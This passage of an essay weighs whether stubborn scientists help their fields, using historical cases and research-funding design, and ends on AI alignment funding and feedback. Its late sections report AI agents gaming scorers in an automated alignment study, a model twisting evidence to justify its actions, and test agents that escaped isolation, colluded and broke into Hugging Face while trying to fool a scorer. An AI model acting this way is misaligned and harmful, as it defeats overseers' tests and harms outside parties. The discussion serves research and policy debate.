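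The search covers only English-language papers in one database, PubMed, and a doctor could have gone on believing that bacteria cause ulcers without publishing on it. Radomski and colleagues suggest checking old funding applications. But if they are right, the ulcer story is not an example of a misleading study that spread too widely, and they doubt another will be easy to find. A study that reaches everyone also reaches the people who can find its flaws, and a field usually splits over such a result instead of abandoning the idea.

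Two researchers had warned in 1940 that the usual stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited them. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, conclude that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s and suggest that scientists had shared too little information about it.

This history weakens the case for stubbornness less than it weakens the case for restricting communication. Almost nobody was pursuing a theory that deserved attention, and a champion in 1945 might have saved decades. But Rosenow had already championed the theory, and his version probably helped discredit the others. Another champion, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He couldn't publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. Although he was stubborn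 and right, other doctors learned almost nothing from him because they never saw his data.

Warren and Marshall had evidence they could show people, so their confidence may well have been justified. In a study of 100 patients, they found the bacteria only in people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. They still needed some persistence. According to a University of Washington lecture, a conference that accepted 90% of submissions rejected theirs, and Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a solution of the bacteria and made himself ill. But they didn't have to hold out for long. *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018) reports that about 10% of the research articles on peptic ulcer from 1986 cited Marshall's 1984 paper, and in 1994 an expert panel in the United States recommended antibiotics.

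### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, which learns by adjusting the connections between them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable connections can't compute some basic functions. They suspected, but didn't prove, that adding layers wouldn't help much. Interest fell, then revived in 1986 when researchers popularized a way to train networks with several layers. By about 2000 interest had fallen again, and most machine learning researchers preferred methods that had better mathematical guarantees and worked about as well on the data they had.

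Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. One of Hinton's main reasons was that the brain learns by changing the strength of its connections, so some method like that had to work. This looks more like an unusual prior than a misjudgment of the evidence. They also had some successes, such as LeCun's network for reading handwritten checks, which banks used in the 1990s. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a program that brought the remaining enthusiasts together.

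A public contest to name the objects in photographs largely settled the matter in 2012. Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network that got about 15% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Many of its central ideas were decades old, but it had far more data and much faster chips than earlier networks. The skeptics of 2000 had therefore been partly right, because on the computers of their day neural networks were often no better than the alternatives.

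Hinton's group was also flexible about everything except the basic idea. They trained networks one layer at a time for several years, then stopped when larger data sets made this unnecessary. Even if they had failed, their persistence would have wasted little research effort, since few people worked on neural networks during the worst years.

### N-rays and cold fusion

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. He detected them by watching a faint spark or a glowing screen in a dark room and judging whether it got brighter. X-rays and radioactivity had been discovered less than ten years earlier, so another ray seemed plausible, and dozens of French scientists soon reported seeing its effects. Leading physicists in Germany and Britain looked for the effects and saw none.

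The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In the dark, he secretly removed a prism that was supposed to spread the N-rays into a spectrum, and the experimenters went on reporting the same measurements. Most physicists lost interest soon afterward. Blondlot didn't, and he declined a blind test that a French magazine proposed. He had wasted a few years of other people's time and ruined his reputation.

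Cold fusion took longer and cost more. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their main evidence was heat they couldn't explain. Any known fusion reaction that produced that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill both men. Several major laboratories failed to reproduce the result within months, and in November a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence unconvincing.

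Utah spent several million dollars on a cold fusion institute that closed in 1991. A company linked to Toyota then paid Pons and Fleischmann to continue in France, and the Japanese government ran its own program until 1997. In 2019 a team of about 30 researchers reported in *Nature* that four years of Google-funded work had found no sign of cold fusion, though they did learn some useful things about metals that absorb hydrogen. The project tested the theory seriously again, and nobody had to be convinced of it beforehand.

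### HIV denial

Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley virologist with a distinguished record in cancer research, began arguing in 1987 that HIV was harmless. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug approved to treat it, and he blamed AIDS in Africa on malnutrition. Scientists could reasonably ask in the 1980s exactly how the virus caused the disease, but people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions were already developing AIDS without any of the habits he blamed.

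A 1995 British study compared death rates among men with hemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Among those with severe hemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 without the virus died each year, versus about 81 in 1,000 with it by the early 1990s. From 1996, combinations of drugs that attack HIV saved many patients' lives.

Duesberg still didn't change his mind. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa put him and other dissenters on an advisory panel, and Mbeki's government delayed providing drugs against HIV. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg was only one influence on the government's decision, but the case shows a harm that the simulations leave out, because they don't model politicians who look for an expert who agrees with them.

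### The amyloid hypothesis

According to the amyloid hypothesis, Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. The genetic evidence for it is strong. Some inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and people with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene involved, are very likely to develop it. But many old people have plenty of amyloid and no dementia, and drugs that targeted amyloid kept failing in trials for about 20 years.

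This time the people accused of stubbornness were in the majority. In 2019 researchers with other theories told the journalist Sharon Begley that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had kept them from getting grants and publishing papers. The supporters said the trials had failed because the drugs were given too late or removed too little amyloid. Lakatos would have asked whether these explanations led to successful predictions, and to some extent they did.

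Lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of nearly 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice it. The drug can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Another antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline modestly, and American regulators approved both.

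The benefit from clearing amyloid suggests that it plays some role in Alzheimer's, but the benefit was perhaps smaller than it should have been if amyloid drives the disease throughout. Supporters can reply that even early Alzheimer's is too late for treatment, and the best way to test that is to give such drugs to people who have amyloid but no symptoms. Because amyloid's role is unsettled, people also dispute how much was lost by persisting with the theory. Companies spent billions of dollars on failed drugs, but nobody knows whether rival theories would have led to better ones with the same money.

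### What such cases can prove

| Case | Evidence at the time | Why people held out | What settled it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Mixed | Rocks they had seen | Magnetic data | A few careers |
| Ulcers, 1980s | New but good | Their own patients | Replication and cures | A few years of rejection |
| Neural networks | Mixed | Analogy with the brain | A public contest | A small field's work |
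| N-rays | Briefly plausible | Trust in their own eyes | A secret test | A few years |
| Cold fusion | Weak within months | Unexplained heat | Failed replications | Tens of millions of dollars |
| HIV denial | Very weak | Rejection of the evidence for HIV | Comparisons of patients; drugs | Lives |
| Amyloid | Strong genetics, failed drugs | The genetics | Still disputed | Billions of dollars, perhaps better theories |

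Whether other people could check a claim is a better guide to who was right than the reasons people gave for holding out. Du Toit, who was right, and Blondlot, who was wrong, both trusted what they had seen themselves. Anyone could test Hinton's network on new photographs, while only people who already believed in N-rays seemed able to see them. The damage also depended less on how stubborn people were than on how much money and power they had, and a stubborn minority usually does little.

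We can't estimate from these cases how often stubborn scientists are right, because people remember the cases for how they ended. Suppose 200 scientists each spend a career on a different unpopular theory, and each theory has a 5% chance of being right. About ten will be right. If historians write about those ten and the three most spectacular failures, but not the other 187, readers will conclude that 77% of stubborn scientists are vindicated.

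All 200 could also have been perfectly calibrated, if each gave her theory a 5% chance and thought the work was worth doing anyway. Du Toit may have thought continental drift was probably right, or only that it deserved a defender, and we can't tell which from his success.

The historical record could also understate the benefits of stubbornness, because forgotten cases are missing from it. Radomski and colleagues say that prematurely abandoned theories are rare, and list continental drift, the bacterial theory of ulcers and Mendel's genetics as the prominent examples. But all three were eventually revived. If a field dropped a true theory and never returned to it, historians would have no reason to list it.

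To get a base rate, someone would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. For example, a historian could take every grant application to study the causes of disease that a large funder received in 1960, including those it rejected. She would pick out the applications that defended a view found in fewer than one in ten papers at the time, then trace what happened to each view over the next 50 years. The proportion that doctors later accepted would be a base rate for unpopular theories. She could also compare theories whose supporters persisted to similar theories whose supporters gave up. This would give some idea of whether persistence made a difference, though supporters may have persisted because their theories were better.

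She couldn't tell from any of this who was overconfident. She would need hundreds of probabilities that the scientists had stated at the time, like those Mitroff asked the Apollo scientists to give.

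## Could funders secure the diversity without overconfident scientists?

A funder who wants someone to work on an unpopular theory can pay for the work instead of hoping that an overconfident scientist will take it up.

Kitcher imagined a philosopher-monarch who directs all research, then set the idea aside because science has no monarch. Viola thinks this overlooks funding agencies, which have some of a monarch's influence. The superintendent of the US Coast Survey was close to such a monarch, because he had to divide resources among scientists. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote the 1879 paper behind Kitcher's model to advise the superintendent.

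### Portfolio allocation

In portfolio allocation, a funder assigns researchers one at a time, each to the approach where they add most to the chance that at least one approach succeeds. With the ten researchers, the funder would assign the first four to A and the fifth to B. Continuing this way would lead to the best split, with seven on A and three on B.

All ten can keep believing that A has a 70% chance. The funder has to estimate the approaches' prospects, but a moderate error does little harm. If she thought A's chance was 60% or 80%, she would put six or eight people on it, and the field's chance of success would fall by less than one percentage point. But an overconfident funder who thought A's chance was 90% would put all ten on it, bringing back the crowding she was supposed to prevent, and the field's chance would fall from 70.0% to 62.5%.

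Real funders also can't assign scientists to methods as a monarch could. Viola points out that they can only make some methods more attractive than others, and that changing methods takes time. A chemist may need weeks to prepare her laboratory for a familiar technique and months to learn a new kind of experiment. Viola therefore suggests creating variety early, through different doctoral programs and hiring. But hiring can entrench a method, because professors committed to one theory are unlikely to choose a candidate who works on a rival theory.

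A large funder may even narrow a field. The European Commission put a very large sum into the Human Brain Project, which planned to simulate a brain on computers, starting from single neurons. In 2014 nearly 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider, partly because they feared that research starting from the brain's high-level functions would suffer.

### Which sources of diversity are worth promoting?

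In 2023 the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor reviewed what keeps scientists in network models exploring, and asked which of these factors people should promote in practice.

| Source of diversity | Main costs | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for less promising work | Hard to coordinate; researchers take career risks | Promote it and compensate the researchers |
| Less communication | Withholds useful data; may leave a field divided | Generally avoid |
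| Demographic diversity | Few | Promote |
| Distrust between groups | Can divide a field permanently | Don't encourage |
| Ignoring marginalized researchers | Injustice and lost credit | Oppose it and promote their work |
| Secret industrial research | Companies learn from others without sharing | Require companies to share |
| Stubbornness and confirmation bias | Can divide a field; may damage public trust | Don't promote |

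To secure the diversity, funders would give most of the money to the most promising theories and reserve smaller amounts for the others, with more for exploration when a correct answer matters more than a quick one. Where laboratories can't easily change direction, a funder could give long grants to a few that already work on unpopular theories. Wu and O'Connor think fairness may also require compensating people on less promising projects, since they are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

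Some experiments would be wrong to fund even if they added a lot of variety. Doctors may not give patients a treatment that experts agree is worse, so a medical funder can support an unpopular treatment only while experts disagree about it. Public funders also control only part of science, since businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States and choose projects for their own reasons.

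Wu and O'Connor make an exception to their advice on communication for the Event Horizon Telescope project, which had four teams produce images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so that no team could pass its mistakes on to the others. But this separation kept tests of a single question independent, whereas Zollman's sparse networks preserve rival theories.

They are more sympathetic to stubbornness than the table suggests. They think a little of it may help a field, so trying to rid scientists of confirmation bias might do some harm. They still think it risky to encourage, because real fields have split over matters of fact and because stubborn scientists who dispute a consensus can make the public trust science less. Such deep traits are also hard to adjust. A funder can double the budget for a neglected theory, but she can't make its supporters slightly more stubborn, or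 make them less stubborn once the theory has had a fair test.

This is a good argument for relying on grants rather than stubborn scientists. It doesn't show that grants work as well as they should, because the models in the review don't include funders, let alone funders who follow fashions or misjudge a field.

### Grants that tolerate failure

Some evidence about real grants comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI chose people rather than projects, funded them for about five years at a time, and tolerated early failure. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and predefined goals, and were hard to renew if the project failed.

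Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work through 2006. They estimated that the program raised the number of papers these scientists published by 39%, and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The scientists began to work on newer topics. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, which suggests they were taking bigger risks and weren't simply better scientists.

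HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records were similar to those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed over time. But HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The award also brought prestige, which could have attracted citations and good students.

The study is still evidence that scientists will take risks without overrating their chances if they are penalized less for failure. It is weaker evidence that such funding would get neglected approaches studied, because HHMI let its scientists choose their own topics, and they could all have chosen the same new one. Grants that tolerate failure lead to bolder projects, but somebody still has to check whether anyone is working on B.

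### Drawing lots

A funder can also choose projects partly by lottery. Reviewers usually reject the weak proposals, sometimes accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Wu and O'Connor favor lotteries for fields where experts disagree about which approaches are promising, because reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar work.

An experiment at a medical school supports their worry about reviewers. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers score 150 proposals, and the highly novel ones got lower scores.

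Several funders have tried lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas, and the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy later ran trials. In a survey of New Zealand applicants, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40% did for other kinds of grant. The British Academy reported a wider range of applicants. These results are mostly about fairness and who applies, and don't show whether the winners explored more approaches or discovered more.

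A weighted lottery could do quite well. Suppose a funder has plenty of applicants for both A and B, and fills each of ten places by a separate draw with a 70% chance of choosing A. On average, the field would succeed about 68% of the time, close to the 70.0% success rate of the best split. The funder wouldn't need to know how much each extra researcher helps.

An ordinary lottery gives every acceptable proposal the same chance, so on average the grants reflect the mixture of proposals. If 95% of the acceptable proposals are for A, there is about a 60% chance that all ten grants go to A. The lottery can fund work on B only if somebody is willing to propose it.

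### What funders can't easily replace

Funders usually know less about an approach than the people working on it. A researcher may have seen many small signs that a method is about to work, none of which would convince a reviewer. Funders can ask experts, but then their decisions reflect the field's current opinion. Viola describes Michael Strevens's argument that this leads to herding. When nobody can measure a project's progress objectively, its reputation depends on other scientists' opinions, so researchers avoid unpopular projects that might lose their funding before producing results.

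Having several funders increases diversity only if they disagree. Five foundations that consult the same 20 experts will probably make much the same mistakes, whereas a researcher who overrates her own idea makes a different mistake from everyone else.

A funder can pay a researcher to work on B but can't make her believe in it. If she privately prefers A, she can do the minimum or gradually redefine the project until it looks like A. Monitoring her more closely may make this worse, because frequent milestones reward work that is sure to produce something by the next report. HHMI avoided the problem by trusting people who already wanted to do the research.

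But the funder can look for people whose training or experience already makes them favor B, rather than persuade others to switch, and these people needn't be overconfident. She needs overconfident researchers only if an approach is so unattractive that nobody with accurate beliefs will work on it for several years, even for a good salary and a secure job. We don't know how common such approaches are.

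Funders may also end up with overconfident scientists unintentionally, because of the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose reviewers score 100 proposals whose true quality averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the reviewers' errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The top proposal will typically score about 85, but its true quality will average only about 68. A researcher who picks the most promising of her own ten ideas overrates it for the same reason.

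The problem is worse if funders rely on applicants' own estimates. Suppose 100 projects each have a 10% chance of success. Ninety applicants say so, and the other ten say 40%. A funder with ten grants who believes them all will give every grant to the overconfident applicants. If she announces that she wants bold proposals, calibrated applicants will learn to say 40% too, and she will no longer learn anything from the estimates.

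A funder can guard against overconfident applicants by discounting large claims, checking how their earlier predictions turned out, and deciding how much to spend on an approach before reading their case for it. This won't screen out every overconfident researcher, and it doesn't need to. Someone who believes in an approach may be the best person to work on it, as long as the funder doesn't let them decide how much money it gets.

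### How funders spread alignment money

Alignment research depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest based partly on guesses, estimates spending by about a dozen private funders. By those figures, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply more than half in 2026.

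Much of this isn't for alignment research in a narrow sense. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

In early 2025, the foundation tried more explicitly to fund a portfolio. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, across 21 research areas. The foundation marked eight as favorites, including tests of whether AI systems could evade human oversight. In interpretability, it wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most popular way to find the features a network represents. Portfolio allocation would also recommend looking beyond a crowded method.

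But it set a high bar for new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems, even though it thought there was an important possibility that no existing approach would be enough. It also acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with." A funder has good reason to avoid proposals it can't judge, but an approach may be neglected partly because few people can judge it.

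In 2026 the foundation moved toward larger bets on particular teams. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This can help an unusual proposal, which has to persuade two people rather than a committee, but it also makes the field's variety depend on the tastes of very few people. One of the foundation's hiring posts, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that a "tiny number" of advisors are holding up most of the philanthropic money that donors want to spend on AI safety.

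A large grant to one organization can fund several ideas. Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Irving, describes Resolution's plan as a portfolio of neglected research bets. But the organization's leaders then decide how to divide the money, so their blind spots matter as much as the foundation's.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has less money and gives smaller grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million in 2026 for 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. At the 2025 launch, the institute said it had deliberately chosen research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the version of the call from its Canadian partner CIFAR, lists eleven of these areas, including cryptography, game theory and cognitive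 science. Many winners, such as economists who study how rules and incentives shape behavior, came from outside the usual alignment organizations.

UK AISI assessed whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver (*How to apply*, 2025). Filling a gap in existing knowledge counted toward relevance, but no criterion covered how many people already worked on an approach. The institute therefore considered the mix of approaches mostly when it chose the research areas. Each of the project's backers could also score applications by its own criteria, which gives some protection against all of them making the same mistake.

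The Alignment Project pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. That protects public money, but HHMI did nearly the opposite. Researchers may also hesitate to build a career on a neglected approach if they can't count on another grant. UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

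ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, backs the Alignment Project but has also concentrated funding on one broad approach. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The plan was to build mathematical models of the world and use them to prove that an AI system's actions would stay within agreed safety limits. ARIA appoints program directors to develop a research vision and choose projects that serve it, so an institution can also have a champion for one approach. This may be what the field needs if other funders neglect that approach, but it depends on how all funders together spend their money, which no single program director controls.

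The funders are also less independent than their number suggests. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes Irving as the UK institute's chief scientist and lists him and two of the institute's alignment researchers as founders. Their team had run the Alignment Project, so people who helped choose Britain's alignment portfolio now lead the organization with Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. They may well be among the best judges in the field, but anything they underrate could now be short of money in two places. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also help fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its $7.5 million contribution is partly meant to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

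The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away much less, has a rule that makes agreement less important. In its 2025 round, three groups of recommenders worked on separate tracks. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes each organization's total as the sum of the groups' recommendations and those of a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", so one group could get an organization some money even if the others recommended nothing.

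Nobody seems to do full portfolio allocation for alignment, but grantmakers do some of it informally. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page about a training placement at the foundation, lists tasks such as assessing how neglected a project is and pitching neglected work to people who might do it. The obvious next step would be for the main funders to publish each year roughly how many researchers and how much money each approach has. The number of areas in a call for proposals doesn't show this, since 21 areas could share the money evenly or one could get nearly all of it.

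### Could funders assign AI systems to unpopular approaches?

If AI systems can do research, a funder might not need to find a person willing to work on B. The funder can instruct an AI agent to work on B without offering it tenure or convincing it that B will work. The funder can also decide in advance how long the agent should continue, which is difficult with a stubborn scientist. If there are only enough people to work on A, this would be a cheap way to continue research on B.

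But copies of the same system may add less variety than the same number of independent researchers. If B is right, three agents that all try the same thing have a 20% chance of success, the same as one researcher, while three independent researchers have a 49% chance. This seems a realistic worry, because nearly all the language-model agents in the map search began at the same point. Funders could use several different models and give them different starting points, although models trained on similar data may still share many assumptions.

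A funder also can't assign agents to an approach that nobody can describe. It could tell an agent to find a new way to align superintelligence, but that instruction doesn't specify which approach to pursue. People with odd convictions are useful partly because they come up with approaches nobody had considered.

Somebody then has to judge the results. Resolution's founders are counting on automated research to speed up their work, but whether it can make progress fast enough is, to them, an open question. A thousand agents could produce more reports on B than the few experts who understand it can check. If grantmakers are already the bottleneck, a funder who buys agents for an unpopular approach will also have to pay people who can tell whether the agents have found anything.

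## Is alignment a field in which stubbornness would help?

Work on an unpopular alignment agenda benefits the field only if somebody can eventually tell whether it succeeded. This is true both when a funder pays for the work and when a stubborn researcher takes it up unprompted. In the simulations, stubbornness helps communities that have rival approaches, learn about an approach only by pursuing it, get results that favor the better approach in the long run, and have time to agree. Alignment meets some of these conditions much better than others.

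Alignment research has rival approaches, but they compete for people and money more than they contradict one another. The scientists in Zollman's model have to choose between two methods, whereas a company can train an AI model with one technique, inspect it with interpretability tools and then watch it with an automated monitor. If approaches can be combined like this, the field may never need to settle on one, and lasting variety does less harm than in Zollman's model. People still have to agree on whether a particular system is safe enough to release, which is hard if they disagree about what counts as evidence.

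Researchers also learn about most alignment approaches only by pursuing them. If everyone stopped working on interpretability, nobody would find out how much it could reveal about a large model. Accidents are an exception, because they provide evidence whatever people are working on, as in Assaad's simulation. But an accident mostly reveals a problem, and rarely shows whether a neglected agenda would have prevented it.

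### Why feedback is weak

Alignment does worst on the condition that results separate good approaches from bad ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can't safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They instead measure proxies, such as its answers on honesty tests, and then have to judge what a good score implies about the behavior they care about. People working to make AI more capable have an easier time because their benchmarks generally measure something close to what they want.

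An alignment method that works on present models may fail on a later system that can plan around it. Researchers can reliably test methods only on models weaker than people, and these models are often easy to catch misbehaving because they write out what they intend to do.

Some alignment failures would become visible only after they had done serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment with nineteenth-century physics, when physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually forced them to give up the idea. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without doing serious harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

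Even many encouraging results may be weak evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding its real aims, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is not hiding them. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and effectively repeat one another, they count as one study, and the chance falls only to 33%.

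A decision at Anthropic shows that researchers can sometimes conclude little from alignment tests. The company trained one version of its model Claude Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, and another version without them. In one exercise, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without the exercises much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it.

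After several security incidents, including one involving Mythos 5, Anthropic ran further experiments and concluded that it had probably made a mistake. It rated models from 1 to 10 on how badly they twisted evidence to justify their actions. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of the boundary exercises averaged about 2.8. Someone who had insisted on keeping the exercises would have been right, but couldn't have proved it from the original scores.

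### The dilemma

In the simulations, stubbornness helped most on problems like this one, where results are noisy and the differences between approaches are small. But Zollman's communities also stayed divided when they had strong priors and little evidence. Suppose one researcher expects a method to work 70% of the time and another expects 30%, each as firmly as if she had already seen 40 studies. If the true rate is 50% and the field produces four informative studies a year, their estimates will still be about 63% and 37% after five years. With 400 studies a year, they would be about 52% and 48% after one year.

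In Zollman's model, more data eventually favors the better method, but an alignment test can be wrong in the same direction every time. If one training method makes models more honest and another only makes them better at honesty tests, everyone who trusts the tests will come to prefer the second method, and more testing will make them surer. A stubborn defender of the first method would then be very useful, but stubbornness would make the second method's defenders just as hard to persuade if somebody invented a better test.

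### Hubris or calibration?

In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky, who helped build the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends some hubris to people who write about very hard questions. He calls such work a wicked problem because the goals keep changing and there's no clear way to tell whether one is making progress. Conscientious people can easily become demoralized and stop. He advises them to build "an unshakable conviction that one has something useful to say", even when they have lost track of what it is.

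This could easily describe alignment research. An alignment researcher who reviewed the essay on LessWrong wrote that it had made them more confident in their decision to continue full time. This is only one testimonial, but it shows the kind of effect defenders of overconfidence have in mind.

Karnofsky's hubris is an odd kind of stubbornness, though. He wants people to interrupt themselves constantly, abandon a thesis as soon as they find they can't defend it, and avoid getting attached to a plan. The conviction he calls unshakable is that carrying on is worthwhile. He also describes telling himself he will finish a draft after about 30 hours of work while knowing it is really several months away. His real estimate is well calibrated, and he uses the absurd goal to get himself started.

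He adds that these vices won't get anyone very far without open-mindedness and self-criticism. Some of his confidence comes from experience. He can spend a day playing video games without panicking because his last five projects went the same way and he finished them. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so alignment researchers have no past successes at the hardest part of their problem to reassure them.

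The opposing view is that weak feedback makes calibration more important. In most sciences, an overconfident researcher does limited damage because an experiment or a rival will eventually correct her. If errors won't be corrected later, researchers need to avoid making them. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems that do alignment research. They think these systems must perform reliably the first time because the field can't count on learning from its mistakes. They don't discuss overconfident human researchers, but their reasoning seems to apply to such people too.

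This is a good argument about safety judgments. It's less persuasive about what to work on, since a researcher who spends five years on a bad agenda hasn't released anything dangerous. But she may also be the person others ask whether the agenda's results can be trusted.

People also can't become calibrated just by deciding to, because calibration takes clear feedback, which alignment lacks. Alignment researchers can still practice on smaller questions, such as whether next month's experiment will work. That should help somewhat, though someone who predicts experiments well could still misjudge what the results imply about a future system. Bowkis and colleagues also say it is hard to check judgments about whether a body of research is broad enough. So funders can't easily tell whether alignment needs more stubborn people.

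### Automated researchers

Feedback has improved a great deal for problems researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests. An agent could earn a good score only by improving on every test, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and worked for up to 48 hours.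 They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw an additional test that Chen and colleagues held back.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost all the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates longer conversations and tries to provoke bad behavior.

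Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents did better on all seven, and on average they passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

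Stubbornness would have added little here. The agents mostly converged on one type of method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On two failures, they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. How widely they explored had no clear relation to how well they did. Without the forum, the agents working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, although that comparison rests on single runs. These results are roughly what the simulations predict for easy problems.

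One experiment by Chen and colleagues hints that variety still matters. They ran extra agents that could use a method only if an AI judge considered it novel. These agents did at least as well as the others on the tests they were optimizing. But in Petri's simulated conversations, the winning novel method was much better than the ordinary one at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy, a difference the original tests couldn't have revealed.

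In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It brought the model's Petri score to 65%, close to the 72% of the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimizing for that score, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures.

The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests themselves. Researchers could not then trust the rapid feedback, so it would no longer be useful.

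### What the incidents of July 2026 taught

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

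The attack was strong evidence that current training can produce dangerous behavior, but it didn't show which alignment method had failed. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation organization where Wijk and Cotra work, wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would address its causes.

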